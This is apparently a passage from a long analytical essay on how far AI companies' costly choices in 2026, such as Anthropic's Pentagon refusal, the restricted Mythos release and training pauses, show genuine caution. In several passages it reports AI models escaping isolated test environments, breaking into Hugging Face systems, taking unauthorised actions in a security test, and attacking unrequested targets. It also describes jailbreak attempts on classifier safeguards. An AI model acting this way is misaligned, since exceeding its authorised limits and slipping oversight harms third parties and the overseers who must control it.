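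A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post complained that people were angrier with Anthropic for breaking safety promises than with OpenAI, which in the reader's view had never taken safety seriously. If people do react this way, a company can avoid their anger by promising little.

### Whether other developers raced to the top

Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic in all:

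| Date | Company |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |

The order fits Anthropic's account, but developers also had other reasons to adopt such policies. Anthropic modelled its own on an approach that METR, then called ARC Evals, was developing for the industry. The British government was already urging developers to adopt similar policies. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, and the seven companies in the last row published theirs around the deadline that many of them had accepted at the summit. Anthropic's example probably mattered most in influencing OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in showing governments that a company could write such a policy. California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to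 produce similar documents.

Competitors copied the idea of thresholds and safeguards more readily than the willingness to pause. Thomas says that other companies adopted the substance of the policy only to a limited extent, and that this is one reason it didn't lead to laws forcing developers to pause.

Competition can also lead developers to weaken their promises. OpenAI published its clause about rivals six months after Anthropic had added one, though there is no evidence that it copied Anthropic. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to drop their own promises to pause without adopting anything like the Risk Reports. By July 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their promises. But the industry had begun to retreat before Anthropic gave up its promise, since OpenAI's clause is older than version 3.0.

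## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's promise to pause lapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its last limits on how the US military could use Claude. Anthropic kept the limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

### Two exceptions and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on the two sides' emails.

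In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that officials were pressing four leading developers to accept such terms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that some of it is legal only because the law is out of date. For instance, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons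 because current models are too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, and offered to help make the models reliable enough.

A Pentagon spokesman quoted by DW said the military had no interest in either use, so the two sides were arguing mainly about who would set the limits. Pentagon officials complained of grey areas, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's last compromise came with legal wording that would let the military ignore the safeguards "at will".

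Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

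### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software, including classifiers meant to detect uses that cross its red lines. OpenAI (2026) said that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that the company had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater".

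Anthropic relied on a contract that ruled out the two uses whether or not they were legal, but the company couldn't enforce this technically or see what the Pentagon did with Claude. OpenAI says it can check for violations, but its contract permits all lawful purposes, which is a weak defence against surveillance that is already legal. Outsiders can't inspect how either arrangement works. They know that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, but not whether it cares less about surveillance than Anthropic does or judged that its software would prevent it.

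### Two rulings

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **What the law covers** | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
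| **Result** | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

On 26 March, the California court had already suspended the measures challenged there. The appeals court had declined to suspend the other designation. In its later ruling, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length.

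On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. By September it had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026).

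### What the refusal cost

Three Anthropic executives estimated the damage in court filings in March, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* summarises:

| Expected or possible loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annual revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million |
| Annual public-sector revenue at risk if defence contractors left | Over $500 million |
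| Future revenue from a partner that switched to a rival's model | Over $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| Possible reduction in total 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions" |

These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. They are also projections by a company trying to persuade judges that it needed urgent help, and the California court suspended the broadest measures within weeks. The loss of the Pentagon contracts is fairly certain, but the projected loss of billions is less so. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them, and one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract.

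Some of the cost fell on other companies. The design software maker Figma had built features on Claude for government customers, and told investors that the dispute might hurt its sales (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026)).

The worst outcome would have been Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic being enforced. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic and also supplied the military. Trump had also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help with the changeover.

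The loss Anthropic expected in February matters more for judging its intentions than the loss it eventually suffered. Nobody knew what a chatbot would be worth when Anthropic chose not to release Claude in 2022, but this time Hegseth had described the penalty to Amodei in person two days before Amodei refused. Anthropic may have hoped that Hegseth was bluffing or that a judge would stop him, but it could hardly have expected to keep the Pentagon's business. In his statement, Amodei offered to help move the work to another supplier.

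The courts' disagreement about the government's motive also affects how much Anthropic lost by the refusal itself. If the California court is right, Anthropic could have refused quietly and lost little more than the contract, because most of the punishment was for arguing in public. If the appeals court is right, the limits themselves led to large losses. The difference matters because the public argument was also the part most likely to win admirers, so an opportunist would have been more willing to accept losses for it than for limits nobody heard about.

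### What Anthropic may have gained

The refusal brought Anthropic some unusual allies. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services and a group of Catholic theologians. Not all of Anthropic's supporters necessarily endorsed its limits. Trade associations, for instance, feared that the government could treat their members the same way.

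Any gain in users or recruits is harder to measure, but we can calculate how large it would have to be. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so about 625,000 extra subscribers would replace the $150 million from Pentagon contracts, ignoring the cost of serving them. Replacing $2 billion would take more than 8 million. An opportunist with a popular chatbot might gamble on gaining 625,000 subscribers, but would have to be very confident to gamble on gaining 8 million.

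Giving in could have hurt Anthropic too. The company argued that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it, and employees who had joined for that purpose might have left. Refusing was therefore a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than for a company whose staff didn't care about such a purpose. An opportunist who had hired idealists would have faced the same pressure, so the refusal doesn't prove that Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

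Anthropic also had a product that the government still wanted. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's next model, Mythos. Refusing would have been riskier for a developer with a weaker model, which would have had less reason to expect the government to come back.

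### Integrity, positioning or a security risk

Amodei told his staff that Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity", while Hegseth called the decision "corporate virtue-signaling". An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that "the virtue is selective", because Anthropic was still profiting, without slowing down, from technology it expected to destroy many civilian jobs.

Hegseth's accusation of virtue-signalling is hard to reconcile with the penalty he imposed on Anthropic. The term usually describes a gesture that requires little sacrifice, and a harsher penalty made the company's refusal look less like one. The journal's criticism is stronger, because a company can sincerely hold to two limits and still do harm elsewhere.

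In court, the government treated the refusal as evidence of danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then emphasised future versions, which they said Anthropic might secretly train to follow "its moral and policy judgments". The California court found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

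The appeals court's majority was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but upheld the designation because the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress didn't mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government, stressed the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

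Anthropic's sincerity therefore hurt its standing with the Pentagon. The refusal gave everyone much the same information, that the company would rather lose money than abandon its principles. That can reassure someone worried about surveillance, but a general may prefer a supplier that gives way under pressure.

### Limits on use and limits on development

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up a large customer to keep a stated limit on how that customer uses its models. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic will be cautious in training or releasing them, because keeping the two limits didn't require it to delay any model. Its promise to pause, which it dropped that week, could have forced it to stop.

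The two decisions are consistent. In his statement, Amodei describes AI as vital for defending democracies against autocratic rivals. Someone who believes this has reason both to refuse to help a democracy spy on its citizens and to avoid falling behind by pausing. Amodei added that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That sacrifice also concerned who could use Claude and for what, and Washington was likely to welcome it.

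Even as evidence about use, the refusal covers only the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. The US military used Claude in its January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The government used an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a sensitive operation as part of its case, but Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Anthropic might also drop its limit on autonomous weapons once it thinks its models are reliable enough, without contradicting anything it has said.

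### The June directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which made refusals like Anthropic's riskier for every developer. According to the law firm Crowell (2026), it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Council on Foreign Relations says the requirement applies to companies that limit use "repeatedly", while FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* says only that agencies may end such contracts. Agencies can terminate "for default", which treats the supplier as failing to meet its obligations and can hurt its chances of winning later work.

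The memo also bars unlawful surveillance, which doesn't address Amodei's concern about surveillance that is legal.

Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon under its limits for about two years. A developer that asks for similar limits now risks losing the contract, and after the September ruling it may also fear a designation. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face that threat if it resisted the secretary's demands.

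A refusal is more convincing when the developer stands to lose more by it, but fewer careful developers can then bear the loss. As in the earlier example of delayed releases, if sending the signal would lose both careful and careless developers more than they would gain from being trusted, neither will send it. When refusing would bring large losses, accepting the government's terms is therefore weaker evidence that a company doesn't care how the government uses its models.

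## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available, although none of its own rules required it to hold the model back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason for the decision, and a footnote says the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

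### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic said the model did nearly all of this without human steering.

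Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The programme then grew, though reports differ on how much. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) cites about 150 organisations by June, while TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* mentions several hundred.

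Anthropic published a lot about a model that most people couldn't use. The system card is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and a separate report covers the risk that the model might act against its developer's wishes. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had found the flaws by April. The hashes don't show whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaws.

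### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The change was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it eventually aimed to release such models widely, once it had better safeguards. But Anthropic had not said how good the safeguards had to be, and it decided for itself when they were ready.

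The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards on almost any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test.

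Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including data from business customers, to help it detect attacks. It later said this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Those costs last as long as the policy does, so they are a better example of an installment cost than the delay, but Anthropic could easily end them by cancelling the policy.

Security specialists got a version called Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

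### Sacrifice, shortage or advertisement

If Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue to prevent harm, the restricted release is good evidence that it is careful. The amount it gave up is the difference between what customers would have paid for Mythos Preview over those nine weeks and what they paid for older Claude models instead. An internal sales forecast from April would be the best evidence of what Anthropic expected to lose. The credits are a poor substitute because Anthropic set the prices used to value them. After using up their credits, participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Two months later, Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50. At those prices, the tokens that $100 million bought in April would have cost $40 million, and Anthropic's own cost of supplying them was presumably even lower.

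An opportunist that cared only about profit might have made the same sacrifice. If criminals had used a Claude model to break into banks and hospitals, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and new regulation while it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Attackers could also have used the model against Amazon and Microsoft, which are both investors in Anthropic, so Anthropic had a financial reason to let the two companies fix their software first.

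A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The price cut is some evidence for this, since a high price is one way to limit demand. The launch of Fable 5 is also some evidence. Anthropic included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, and subscribers then had to buy credits until the company had more capacity. Records showing that the release date depended on new data centres would make the case much stronger.

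In the June launch, however, Anthropic responded to short capacity by releasing the model to everyone and rationing its use. It could have handled a shortage in April similarly, by selling Mythos Preview to any business willing to pay a high price. A shortage doesn't explain why it instead chose customers for their role in securing software and limited what they could do with the model. A shortage would still have reduced the revenue Anthropic gave up by restricting the release, because it couldn't have collected all the revenue that a general release seemed likely to bring.

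The most common objection was that Anthropic was advertising. Critics had said the same of GPT-2, and this time Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, lists the withheld model, the stock market filing, a call for the industry to slow down and the release of Fable 5, all within a few months. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an expert who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model or tell what role humans had played in its discoveries.

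Evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated would favour the marketing explanation, but an accurate description would not rule it out, because accurately describing a frightening model also impresses investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts the case with GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld without knowing what the model could do, whereas Anthropic had specific attacks to worry about. Knowing of specific attacks makes Anthropic's fear more reasonable, but it also makes the announcement more effective as advertising.

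### How large the jump was

Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on the model's abilities in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, both of which an attacker needs: finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws.

To measure the second skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and both models scored close to the maximum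 on older tests.

The model's advantage at finding flaws was harder to measure. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security start-up AISLE said some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

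Organisations that tried the model had mixed opinions. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged it to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but its praise also covered OpenAI's models. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

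Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the model's ability to write exploits was real, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This partly supports both Anthropic and its critics. The evidence is strongest for writing exploits, the ability that is especially useful to attackers and so gave Anthropic the most reason to restrict access. But Anthropic's publicity emphasized the thousands of flaws the model had found, and the evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker.

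AISI had tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field where models were already improving quickly. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. AISI's results are better evidence than claims by Anthropic or its partners, some of which have invested in the company.

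### How rivals and governments responded

Software makers responded most directly, by fixing flaws the model had found. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had patched the three flaws Anthropic used as examples by the time it announced them. But they would have had the same reason to fix the flaws whatever they thought of Anthropic's motives.

OpenAI also released a restricted model in May. Claw Times, a small news site, describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as a more permissive version of GPT-5.5 for people defending critical infrastructure, while the ordinary version kept its standard safeguards. In June, Anthropic similarly offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to specialists. The two companies may have influenced each other, or they may have separately chosen an obvious way to sell a product that is useful to both attackers and defenders.

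Governments mostly responded to the danger that Anthropic described. The European Commission negotiated for access to the model and, according to PPC Land (2026), confirmed an agreement on 1 June. The US government intervened several times in the following weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Invited developers to give it early access to their most capable models |
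| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lifted the restrictions on both models |

The order of 12 June covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

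Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a problem. As Anthropic understood it, someone had got around the safeguards by asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

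Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic added further safeguards. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic promised the government more early access to future models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

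The order suggests that the restricted release did not reassure officials about Anthropic's judgement or make them more willing to accept its word that Fable 5 was safe. Anthropic had spent two months explaining how dangerous this class of model could be, and officials seem to have believed those warnings.

### Restraint under pressure

OpenAI also restricted a new model, GPT-5.6, which it announced on 26 June and gave only to a small group of trusted partners, around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Its reason was different. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was restricting the model at the US government's request, and RANE, a risk analysis firm, described OpenAI as acting under pressure. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and objected to making such restrictions the "long-term default", arguing that they keep the best tools from users and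 defenders. It had also judged that Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, did not reach the highest danger level for hacking in its own safety framework.

The restriction is therefore weak evidence of how careful OpenAI is. A careful company and an opportunistic one would both have had reason to agree, especially two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to switch off its best models. OpenAI at least said openly that it was acting on a request, when it could have presented the limited release as its own idea. Its safety testing is somewhat better evidence. The company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for ways past the model's safeguards. But a company that expects government scrutiny also has a commercial reason to do such testing.

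Someone who saw only the lists of who had access could easily confuse voluntary restraint with restraint imposed by the government. In April, Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In late June, only selected organisations could use Mythos 5 because of a government decision. The government may also have had some influence on the April decision, since Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials, but there is no sign that they asked for the restriction.

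The executive order of 2 June is likely to prolong this confusion. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, which the industry feared would delay its products. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. But ten days after the order, developers learned that the government had other ways to stop a release, so some may take part because they are afraid to refuse.

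The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. A month's delay could now mean that a company is worried about its model, following the scheme, or both.

In the earlier example of noisy signals, an outsider who saw a delay became 75% confident that the developer was careful, up from 50%. Suppose the scheme persuades half of the developers that would have released at once to delay instead. Careful developers then delay 95% of the time instead of 90%, and opportunists 65% instead of 30%, so a delay raises the outsider's confidence only to 59%.

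Outsiders could still learn something from a company that waits much longer than the scheme requires, or that delays a model the scheme doesn't cover. The second case will be hard to recognise, because the public may not know whether a particular model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that using a classified set of tests.

### What happened before the release

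A release is visible and has a date, so it is easier to check than most of what a developer does. Anyone can confirm that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public sale in April and began selling Fable 5 to the public in June. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the public heard about it and fifteen weeks before Fable 5 went on sale.

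Before releasing the model internally, Anthropic took one new precaution, a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the security think tank IST, notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, during internal use that Anthropic was monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Outsiders know about these incidents because Anthropic chose to describe them, and could not have learned of them from the decision to withhold the model.

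Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that staff used Mythos Preview heavily to write code and generate data, and also used it for research and training models. Withholding it from customers therefore did not stop Anthropic from using it to build its successors. The restriction may also have given the company an advantage, because competitors couldn't use the model for their own research.

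The restricted release also did not fully show how people outside the company were using the model. Anthropic had presented Project Glasswing as a defensive effort, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against American adversaries.

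## The 2026 calls to slow down, and the delays that followed

The restrictions on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 limited who could use the finished models. In the summer of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about whether to build the next models more slowly.

That July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need. They didn't ask for a slowdown to begin or ask anything of their employers. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

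Signing the statement required almost no sacrifice. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours. An employee takes little risk by agreeing with the boss in public, so the statement is better evidence of what insiders believed than of what they would give up. Some signatories were aware of the difference between supporting a slowdown and being willing to make one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like developers to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

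### The August pauses

OpenAI was the first to announce that it had stopped some training. In July its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the highest danger level in its safety framework.

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested smaller ones. Many other jobs involving Astra were also on hold until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier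 research". It also estimated that its new monitoring systems added about 20% to the computing power used by the work they monitored.

OpenAI had promised something like this in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's framework committed it to pause development when a model reached that danger level, and that it had never before paused any development for safety reasons. The framework had therefore tied OpenAI's hands to some extent. It is debatable whether OpenAI fully kept the promise, because it called the evidence about Astra preliminary and continued any Astra training that met the stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, and the next version will show whether the company still wants to be bound by such a promise.

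The interruption was brief. By 11 September OpenAI had launched Astra, and customers were using it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In mid-August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Because experiments vary in size, OpenAI could still have paused its largest runs, but its research as a whole didn't stop.

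Outsiders probably misread which company had paused first. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. When OpenAI announced a pause four days later, Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The dates suggest that Anthropic's pause had already begun when Axios wrote that OpenAI had paused first. Anthropic's pause couldn't reassure rivals or regulators until the company disclosed it.

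Anthropic also set aside other work during its pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Pretraining researchers switched to working on safeguards. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work.

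Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether the two pauses meant the employees' statement had succeeded. The incidents are a simpler explanation. Both companies had found that their models could get out of test environments or misbehave in them, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a company that cared only about its share price would have wanted to prevent a second break-in. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered OpenAI's effort legitimate, but also told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. An opportunist would also want to keep its staff, so this reason for pausing doesn't show that a developer is careful.

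Helen Toner thought OpenAI's pause was a good sign. She argued that pacing means taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety standard. Steven Adler wanted pacing to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Three steps and a challenge

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about these dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

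He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, so it had promised to let outsiders watch it but not to slow down by itself. The second step needed competitors to agree, and Amodei said that some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support. The third needed China's cooperation. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes coordination attractive as a policy, but readers can infer little about a developer's intentions from its call for coordination, since an opportunist wouldn't expect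 to lose anything by making the same call.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the call on the day it appeared. Their endorsements made it harder for any of them to oppose regulation later, but like Anthropic's conditional promises, they would require a company to act only if its rivals did too.

OpenAI's leaders had already said similar things. According to Siddiqui, Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued that no company should keep scaling at maximum speed. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that OpenAI reported that same day that it was getting 3.1 days of work from its AI agents for every day worked by a human.

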